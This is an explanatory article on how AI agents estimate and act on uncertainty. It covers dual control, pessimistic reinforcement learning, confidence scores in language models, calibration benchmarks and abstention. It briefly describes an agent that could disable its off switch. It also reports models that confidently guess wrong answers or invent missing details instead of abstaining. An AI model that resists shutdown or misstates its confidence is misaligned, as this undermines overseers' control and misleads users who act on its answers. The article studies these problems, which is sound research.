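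Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also noted that an agent with another source of information might disable the switch and learn what it needs before deciding. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, possibly including the part of the program that represents uncertainty. Uncertainty about goals gives a well-built agent a reason to accept correction, but people still need a switch that works on a badly built one. Similarly, the guarantees for the pessimistic agent and the agents that learn from a mentor don't hold if the true world, or the mentor's true policy, isn't among the possibilities they consider.

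### Caution that cuts off its own evidence

An agent can also be right to be uncertain and then stay uncertain because of how it responds. Control engineers call an extreme case the turn-off phenomenon. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a controller that tries to bring an error $x$ to zero. The next error is $ax + bu$ plus noise, where $u$ is the controller's action. It knows $a$ but not $b$, the effect of its action, which has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Minimising the average cost of the next step gives

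$$u = -\frac{a\,m\,x}{U + m^2 + s^2},$$

where $U$ is the penalty on effort. This is Brainard's rule for acting less when an effect is uncertain, with an added cost of effort. If the noise has variance $Q$, the controller's uncertainty after it observes the result is

$$s^2_{\text{next}} = \frac{s^2 Q}{u^2 s^2 + Q}.$$

A small action reveals little because the noise hides its effect. The table compares the cautious controller with one that ignores its uncertainty and acts at full strength. In both cases, $a$, $m$, $x$ and $Q$ are 1 and $U$ is 0.

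| Variance of the effect | Size of the cautious action | Variance removed by the cautious action | Variance removed at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The controller that most needs to learn hardly acts, so it learns little. Acting at full strength isn't a good solution either, because when the variance is 100, it gives an average squared error of 100, excluding noise, compared with 0.99 for the cautious action.

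The cautious rule is the best one if only a single step remains. It goes wrong over longer periods because it doesn't account for how useful the information from an action could be later. Dual control methods do account for this, but Klenske and Hennig note that an exact solution is infeasible for most systems. A controller can still learn while planning for the worst case. The one in Rantzer (2026), *Minimax optimal dual control*, plans against the worst disturbances and model parameters, and adds random variation to its actions until it has enough data.

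Pessimistic reinforcement learning has the same problem when an agent has to collect its own data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a common method that subtracts a penalty proportional to uncertainty from each action's estimated value. Suppose a familiar action has an estimated value of 5 with almost no uncertainty, and a new one has an estimated value of 6 with a penalty of 2. The agent scores the new action at 4 and never tries it, so the penalty never shrinks. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) finds that lower estimates inhibit exploration while upper estimates encourage it. The penalty is less of a problem for an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset, because it can't try new actions anyway.

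An agent without a mentor has few ways to avoid disaster. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), it can either act or abstain in each round. Abstaining always earns zero and doesn't reveal what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar cases are common enough. If every case is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely learn when to act, so the agent should always abstain.

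Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes by experimenting only near familiar cases. They assume that the reward for acting changes at a limited rate as cases become less familiar. If acting earns 1 in a familiar case and the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, a trial three units away can't lose more than 2 on average. The algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and only where evidence hasn't already shown that acting is harmful. The region is larger when more rounds remain, much as a forager with a longer future has more reason to try an unknown berry that can't kill it.

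### Why a stiff arm can still learn

People who stiffen an arm against an unfamiliar force are also being cautious, but they still make the movement and feel the force. In *Increasing muscle co-contraction speeds up internal model acquisition during dynamic motor learning*, James Heald, David Franklin and Daniel Wolpert tested how stiffening affects learning and found that it sped learning up. Stiffening could have slowed learning, since a stiff arm makes smaller errors and people learn from errors.

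The experiment had three groups of 12 people. One group practised tensing the arm while a robot pushed the hand 50 times in varying directions, and another practised relaxing it. The pushes moved the hand an average of 1.7 centimetres in the tensed group and 23.2 centimetres in the relaxed group. The third group skipped this stage. Everyone then reached for targets while the robot pushed the hand sideways with a force that increased with the hand's speed.

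The table shows how much of the sideways force people had learned to counter in advance, judging by how hard they pushed against a straight channel.

| Group | Force countered early on | Force countered at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff | 43.5% | 86.9% |
| Relaxed | 33.2% | 78.9% |
| No training or instructions about stiffness | 32.6% | 85.9% |

The stiff group learned faster at first, but the differences at the end weren't statistically significant. Across all participants, those who tensed their muscles more also tended to learn more.

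Smaller errors probably don't explain the whole advantage. In the first few movements, the stiff group strayed about as far from a straight line as the group without instructions, yet it learned faster. Another possible explanation is that tense muscles correct errors more strongly, and that the nervous system learns from its own corrections. People in the stiff group may also have tried harder, because the experimenters told them to stay on the line and gave the third group no such reminder.

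Machines can also be cautious and keep collecting evidence. A drone that gives a walker more room still observes every step, so it can move closer again once its predictions improve.

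## How artificial agents estimate their uncertainty, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The drone could check its confidence in its predictions every time the person took a step. A language model usually can't do this, because it gets no feedback on whether an answer was right before the user acts on it. Its uncertainty estimate has to come from its own probabilities, further answers, other models or its internal activity. All of these contain some information about mistakes, but they work best on familiar questions with one right answer, and much less well on unfamiliar cases, questions with several right answers and errors the model makes consistently.

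### Token probabilities, stated confidence and self-checks

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. The confidence score that takes the least computation is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Long answers have low products just because they have more tokens, so many systems use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.88 here.

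Either way, the score measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that could answer "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra" divides its probability between two wordings of the same correct answer. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails raise a related problem with questions about chance, where the token probabilities should match the odds. A model simulating a fair die should give each number a probability of one sixth, so a low token probability there doesn't indicate a mistake.

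Companies often don't let users see token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. This works with every model and adds almost nothing to the cost. The number is generated text, though, so it may depend on how the user phrases the request. It can also be coarse. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or 80 to 100%. A user who accepted only answers above a confidence threshold would have accepted almost the same ones at 40% as at 70%.

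A third method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) found this score consistently poor on two standard sets of questions. Yet a similar self-check let the small model in the section on abstention rules answer far more science questions at the same error rate. Results vary so much that a designer can't assume the method will work without testing it on the model and questions at hand.

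### Agreement among answers and among models

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Since the model can word the same answer in many ways, the software first groups answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another model. It then calculates the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It outputs "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. Treating these as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Merging the three that mean Canberra leaves two groups, with shares of 80% and 20%, and an entropy of

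$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

More than half of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. The table adds two cases in which even the corrected score misleads.

| Question | Meanings among ten answers | Entropy (bits) | What the model actually knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 8 Canberra, 2 Sydney | 0.72 | The right answer, with some doubt |
| Capital of Australia | 10 Sydney | 0 | It is consistently wrong |
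| Name a princess in *Frozen* | 7 Elsa, 3 Anna | 0.88 | Both of the right answers |

The *Frozen* question comes from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025), a study of questions with more than one right answer. The model in the bottom row has the highest entropy of the three and has made no mistakes.

On questions with one right answer, grouping answers by meaning clearly improves uncertainty estimates. In the earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the external filter that worked well used entropy over meanings, and 85% of the answers it withheld were wrong. At the same coverage, only 59% of the answers withheld by a filter using token probabilities were wrong. The drawback of grouping by meaning is that the model has to answer every question several times.

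An ensemble compares the predictions of several models for the same input. Designers train the models on the same data from different random starting points. The formula in the first section turns their predictions into an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is high when each model is sure but they disagree. Training several copies of a large language model is expensive, so some researchers imitate an ensemble with dropout, running one model repeatedly with random parts switched off. Neither method detects a mistake that all the models, or all the runs, make.

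### Reading the activity inside a model

A probe is a small program, often just a weighted sum, that computes a confidence score from the activity inside a language model as the model answers. Researchers fit the probe to predict which answers are right, using answers whose correctness they already know. Once fitted, it needs only one answer per question, and its score doesn't depend on how the model describes its own confidence.

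Some evidence suggests that such a score can use information that a model's outputs leave out. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) concludes that a model already contains a signal about correctness before it is trained to state its confidence, and that this training mainly improves how the signal reaches the output. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to be more accurate often weakened its own confidence signals, but a probe refitted afterward separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as before.

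The main weakness of a probe is that it has to be fitted again for each new model, model version or kind of question. Fitting it requires labelled mistakes, and it may miss a new kind of mistake that produces a different pattern in the model's activations.

### Why training data don't show a model its ignorance

A learner who has seen a coin land heads once in two flips and one who has seen 500 heads in 1,000 should both give heads a probability of one half, but only the first should think the coin could easily be biased. Training examples can't teach this difference directly, because each one contains a case and an outcome, such as heads, but no label for how much the learner knew beforehand.

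Some methods try to train a model to express epistemic uncertainty by having it output a spread of probabilities instead of a single one. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why the usual training scores don't reward a spread that reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Suppose one model outputs 0.5 for a coin toss and another gives equal weight to 0.3 and 0.7. There are two obvious ways to score them.

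| Scoring method | Penalty for 0.5 | Penalty for 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then take the squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Take the squared error of each, then average | 0.25 | 0.29 |

If the score uses the averaged probability, both models do equally well, so training favours neither. If it averages the errors, training favours the model that represents the odds as exactly known, even after two flips.

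Designers can add a term to the score that discourages a narrow spread. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, a 2024 test of such models, found that a model's estimate of its own ignorance then depended largely on how strong its designers had made this term. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) report more generally that no scoring rule seems to reward faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way that ordinary scoring rules reward accurate probabilities.

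Ensembles avoid this problem because their spread comes from repeated training instead of being learned from a score. But the spread measures only how much the models differ, so it misses errors they share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman show this in *Position* with a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side and hardly at all on the other. The networks in their ensemble all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so their predictions agreed where they were most wrong, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low.

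Each network also learned to estimate the noise in the data, but its estimate included its own systematic error. If the true noise has a variance of 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of about $0.01 + 0.5^2 = 0.26$. An agent that trusted this estimate would conclude that the situation was random and that more information wouldn't help.

### Whether methods can tell randomness from ignorance

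The difference between uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty from chance matters when an agent must choose whether to search for a fact or accept that the outcome is open. Tomov and colleagues prove that a prediction alone can't show which kind is present. In the first section's examples, the odds are even for both a fair coin and an unfamiliar Swahili word.

An ensemble doesn't solve this either. Suppose three models each assign all their probability to a different component of fire (heat, fuel or oxygen). They disagree as much as possible, but if the question asked for any one component and the three were equally common answers, their averaged prediction would be exactly right. Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers, and estimated how common each answer was from how often it occurred in text. Existing methods of estimating uncertainty did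 little better than chance at finding where a model's predictions departed from these frequencies.

Outside language, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods for predicting numbers. The researchers kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outputs themselves, so they could calculate how uncertain a learner should be in each case. Rank correlations between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The best methods therefore gave a rough but usable ranking of epistemic uncertainty, while the worst were close to useless.

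One method's estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty ranked the cases in almost the same order, so they were effectively a single estimate. Some correlation is justified, because noisy regions are also harder to learn about, but most methods' estimates were more strongly correlated than the true quantities. Every method's estimates also tracked the spread of plausible answers better than the expected error of the method's own prediction, the weakness that Jiménez and colleagues describe.

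Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, question the usual tests of these methods. They compared 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, using the spread of labels as a stand-in for the true probabilities. This let them work out how much of a model's error a better model could have avoided. On one large set, the methods' rankings at finding avoidable errors were only weakly related to their rankings at spotting unfamiliar images, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. A method that does well at one task may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

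The same study supports using total uncertainty to decline the cases an agent is most likely to get wrong. An agent with only this aim doesn't need to know where the uncertainty comes from. Separating the uncertainty by source could help an agent with other aims, but in the two datasets best suited to showing this, using both estimates brought a typical method only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using the better one alone. Paplhám and colleagues add that total error and avoidable error rise together in most existing datasets, so these datasets can't show whether a good separation would be worth having.

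### How well the scores work in language models

In *ConfidenceBench*, 15 models answered 200 four-option questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. The questions included calculations, exact words from famous books, and facts unavailable to any model, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score, on which lower is better. Guessing every answer with a stated confidence of 25% gives a score of 0.1875.

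Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Stronger models have appeared since, but Flash-Lite was one of the newest in the test, so a newer model won't necessarily score better. Within a generation, larger models scored better than smaller ones.

One volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. However, the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. If each had stated their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini 3.1 Pro (right 82.7% of the time) would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer (right 70.5% of the time) 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question improved on those scores by 28% for Gemini and by half for the volunteer. The volunteer therefore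 seems to have had a better sense of which answers were wrong, although one person is weak evidence about people in general.

Tests that use real questions can't compare a model's estimate with the true probability, because each question reveals only one outcome. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses invented cases with known probabilities. For example, a model might see several descriptions with their outcomes, then read one of a paper under review whose chance of acceptance is exactly 86%. The benchmark measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the stated probability is exactly right.

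No model had the smallest error on every task. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest on a lending task and a security audit. Giving a model more examples sometimes increased its error. GPT-5.6 Luna's average error on peer review was 0.20 with no examples and 0.41 with 50, though the effect of examples varied considerably between runs. An error of 0.20 is equivalent to giving a fair coin a 79% chance of landing heads, and an error of 0.41 to giving it an 87% chance. With the same examples, the error of Jev, a model built specifically for such decisions, fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.20.

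Dai and colleagues also show that a test can find miscalibration where there is none. When they scored the true probabilities as if a model had produced them, a standard measure still gave an error above zero, because a limited number of outcomes rarely matches the probabilities exactly. If 20 answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 70% by about eight percentage points on average. Small differences between models on a few hundred questions may therefore be due entirely to chance.

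*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares how well stated confidence, agreement among samples and a combination of the two separate correct answers from incorrect ones in models that reason before answering. AUROC, averaged over the models, ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 depending on the task, the measure and the number of samples. The combined measure did best, presumably because the other two fail on different questions.

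The table shows what these figures would mean in use for a model that gets 80% of questions right and withholds the 20% of its answers with the lowest confidence. It assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors among the answers it gives |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.63 | 17% |
| 0.78 | 13% |
| 0.94 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 0% |

The filter removes more than two thirds of the errors and loses one answer in five at the top of the range, but at the bottom it discards many good answers and removes few errors.

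### Rewarding right answers and rewarding honest confidence

Developers now improve models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for each right answer to problems in mathematics or programming. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this training greatly improves reasoning but leaves models far too confident in their wrong answers. The reward has the same fault as the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because it penalises a confident error no more than a hesitant one.

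A reward can include the stated confidence as well. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that does this with a scoring rule. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q-z)^2.$$

When a model's true chance of being right is $p$, its average reward is highest if its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, and that maximum is $p^2$. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Once it states 60%, it can raise its average reward only by getting better at the task, so the reward favours both accuracy and honesty.

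In practice, improving a model's accuracy can still interfere with improving its calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that the two require conflicting adjustments to the model, so they separate the two parts of the training. Their models were then about as accurate as under the ordinary reward and much less overconfident. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to having the model write its confidence as text, which adds randomness to the training signal. Its method instead calculates the confidence directly from the model, and accuracy and calibration both improved in mathematics and programming.

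Designers can also choose whether the remaining errors should tend towards overconfidence or underconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes rewards that favour one or the other, and finds that the trained models tend to err in the direction their reward favours. Under the penalties used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, the loss from overconfidence could be up to nine times the loss from underconfidence, so a designer might deliberately accept some underconfidence.

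The best argument for this kind of training is that it makes the remaining errors easier to catch. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, a model's reasoning was no less accurate after training, and most of its wrong answers had low stated confidence, so a filter could catch most of them.

### When a consistent answer is probably right

A different paper called *Position*, on language models, criticizes the whole approach, arguing that most methods only cluster a model's answers and measure how consistent they are, without checking them against the facts. A model that always gives the same false answer will look certain, as in the second row of the Canberra table, so a designer who relies on the score may feel safer than they are.

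Tomov and colleagues supply the best reply for questions with one right answer. Consistency can't prove that an answer is right, but a model that was often both consistent and wrong would have a poor record overall. Suppose a model counts as confident when it gives one answer at least 95% of the probability. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most 5%, which costs the model at least $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$ on the usual training score. Let the model be confident on 80% of questions and have an average loss of 0.2. The share of its confident answers that are wrong can then be at most

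$$\frac{0.2}{3 \times 0.8} \approx 8\%.$$

The true share may be much smaller. So on questions that the model generally handles well, its confidence is good evidence that its answer is correct, even though the calculation includes no fact-checking.

The reply also depends on the average loss staying low. If the questions change and the average loss rises to 1.5, then under the bound up to 63% of confident answers could be wrong, while the model's answers might look just as consistent as before. The criticism is therefore strongest for unfamiliar questions. Designers can test a score on familiar questions to learn how much to trust it, but an average from last month's questions won't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently on a new kind of question.

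### When new cases differ from the training data

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, and that dividing their raw scores by a single well-chosen number largely corrected this. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues found that such corrections worked poorly when the images were altered, for example by blur or noise, and that ensembles were more reliable.

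Recent tests suggest that how well uncertainty estimates detect a change in the data depends as much on the kind of change as on the method. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on measurements of white wines, then tested whether the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rose for red wines. The best methods separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98. But calculating the distance to the training data did equally well, because red wines differ so much from white ones in these measurements.

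They then compared red and white wines that were equally far from the training data and differed only in how their features combined. The best AUROC fell to 0.67. The two methods that had best matched the true uncertainty in the main benchmark scored only 0.55 and 0.53, barely better than chance. A program trained specifically to tell the wines apart reached 0.95, so the features contained enough information to distinguish them.

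One cause is that a network can treat an unfamiliar input as familiar. Each layer turns its input into a new set of features, and training need not preserve differences that don't affect the training answers. If the features of a strange case end up close to those of a familiar one, nothing calculated from them can reveal the difference. Wizgall and colleagues tested a constraint that makes a network preserve distances between inputs. It raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.1 in four methods that rely on a single network's features, but made no difference to ensembles.

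For language models too, the best way to estimate uncertainty depends on the kind of question. In *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, scores based on token probabilities and similar information worked better on familiar sets of questions. On a set designed to go beyond the model's training, the best scores were based on entropy across samples and on how far the model's internal activity was from familiar activity. An agent would need to know whether a question was unfamiliar to pick the right score, but detecting unfamiliar questions is part of the score's purpose.

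### Human uncertainty and moral questions

If a language model were unsure about the same things as its users, they could guess when to check its answers. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared the uncertainty of 30 fairly small open models with that of people on the same questions. They treated people as uncertain when their answers were spread over several options or they took a long time to respond.

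The match between the models' uncertainty and people's was usually weak to moderate. It was clearest on multiple-choice questions of general knowledge and almost absent when the models had to write their own answers. Larger models didn't match people any better. Training models to follow instructions made the match worse and often harmed their calibration too. The models' internal activity again held more information about human uncertainty than their output did. For one model, Gemma 2 9B, a probe of this activity predicted human uncertainty with a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best score based on token probabilities.

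Moore and colleagues also report that the models tended to be better calibrated than the people. Each model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less on at least one score, while the human figures were between 0.21 and 0.45. This comparison is doubtful. The calculation for the models grouped many questions together, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel, while the calculation for the people took the error on each question separately. Also, nobody had asked the participants how sure they were, so their "confidence" was inferred from the spread of answers and from response times.

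Calibration has no clear meaning on moral questions, because there is no answer key to show how often a model is right at a given confidence. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) instead compared 32 open models with a large earlier survey, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The researchers varied nine features, such as the number of people in each group, their ages and whether they were crossing legally.

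Confidence varied more between models than between dilemmas. Most of Google's Gemma models were confident about nearly every dilemma, while most of Meta's Llama models were confident about few. People strongly favoured saving the larger group but had no clear preference about whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident about both choices.

Kwon and colleagues then made the models less certain by randomly switching off some of their internal connections. At the higher of two settings, the preferences of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human averages. This may be weak evidence about moral judgement, because random disruption tends to weaken every preference and averages over people who disagree are moderate. A model with extreme preferences would move closer to those averages whatever the reasons behind them, without getting any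 better at recognising which dilemmas are hard. If an agent referred dilemmas to a person whenever its moral confidence was low, the number it referred would depend mainly on which model its designers had picked.

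## What language models do when they are unsure

A vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a language model how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so the model should ask. Whether it asks depends on more than how well it can estimate its uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of whether models hold back when they can't answer reliably.

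### Six kinds of question without a good direct answer

The test draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues sort them into six kinds, which the table lists with made-up examples.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What did Cleopatra dream about on her last night? |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? (She won two.) |
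| Out of date | Who won yesterday's match? |
| Subjective | Which city is the best to live in? |
| Missing context | Tom buys some apples at 40p each. How much does he pay? |
| Unclear intent | How far is Cambridge? (In England or Massachusetts?) |

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, abstain when a question can't be answered as asked. A model passes if it declines to answer, asks for the missing detail, points out the problem or includes a clear caveat. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model was consistently ahead. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size hardly mattered. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as with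 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues took two models trained to reason at length before answering and compared them with the ordinary models their developers had started from. Reasoning training made the models more accurate on questions with answers, but it reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on. When a word problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often invented one. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse.

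Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general claim, and similar tests on o1 gave mixed results. But Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved over the earlier stages, then fell in the last one, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The reasoning models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that such models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that models often have an estimate of their uncertainty but fail to act on it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a remedy in its title, consistent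 with the finding that longer reasoning doesn't help.

### Knowing more and guessing less in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests newer models in a different way, with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions have answers, so lack of knowledge is the only good reason for a model to decline. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined.

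Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but scores only 46. Combining the published figures gives a rough breakdown for both models. The last three rows show points per 100 questions under different penalties, with one point for each right answer.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
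| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Points if a wrong answer loses nothing | 59 | 68 |
| Points if a wrong answer loses 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Points if a wrong answer loses 9 | 18 | −130 |

When Fable 5.1 fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining about two thirds of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable is the better choice for someone who can check every answer effortlessly, but a much worse one for someone who acts on the answers without checking them. However, the bottom row applies the penalty after the models have answered, and Fable might decline more often if its instructions mentioned one.

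A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Newer versions of a model don't always guess less. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains from factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Fable 5 ranked first in factual recall but fifteenth in avoiding wrong answers.

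The clearest change since 2025 is that some leading models now know a lot and give few wrong answers. A test of factual recall has no questions with missing details or false premises, so these results don't show that the models would ask for the dog's weight. *PhantomBench* (2026) covers a different gap by asking about concepts that don't exist. How a model handles these questions is a good guide to how it handles real but rare concepts.

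### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It can learn grammar from patterns in the text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can learn a birthday only if the collection includes it. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared. The result holds even if the collection contains no mistakes, but it assumes that the model's probabilities match the text reasonably well, as they usually do before later training.

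That later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but the exam-style tests described in the first section discourage this. Suppose two models know the same 60 answers out of 100. Model A declines the other 40 questions, while model B guesses and gets 4 of them right. B scores 64 on accuracy and A scores 60, although B has given 36 false answers. If each false answer lost a point, A would still score 60 but B would score 28. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose their training methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up selecting for guessing.

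A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how accuracy scores can discourage a useful safeguard. Four leading models from late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then checked whether its two answers agreed, and the software withheld the answer if they didn't. The share of wrong answers below is calculated from the published accuracy and net scores.

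| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every right one. A developer judging only by accuracy would still have rejected it for all four models.

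Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because in Tülu 3, abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns by imitating example replies and isn't rewarded for lucky guesses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few questions with missing context. A model may train on thousands of complete word problems without one example of a reply that asks for a missing number.

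### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when mistakes carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large. The four models they tested declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

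*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests the proposal on 12 versions of small open models and finds that they barely respond to the stated threshold and respond far more to the wording of the prompt. With a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

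Poor confidence estimates could have caused the failure, so the experiment also gave each model a candidate answer, the probability that it was right and the scoring rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, so they couldn't apply the rule even with the probability supplied. These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested responded at least partly. Still, a high rate of declining doesn't show that a model is taking the stakes into account, because it may only be reacting to the phrase "I abstain".

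Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Even a model that adjusts perfectly to a stated threshold must therefore infer that getting a drug dose right matters more than getting a quiz answer right.

### Training a model to stop

A developer can build the penalty into training instead. One method that Zhang and colleagues tested, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above a half.

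*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, with 1 for success, 0 for an error and an adjustable value $c$ for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". A model should fall back whenever its chance of success is below $c$, but ordinary reinforcement learning often produced a model that always fell back.

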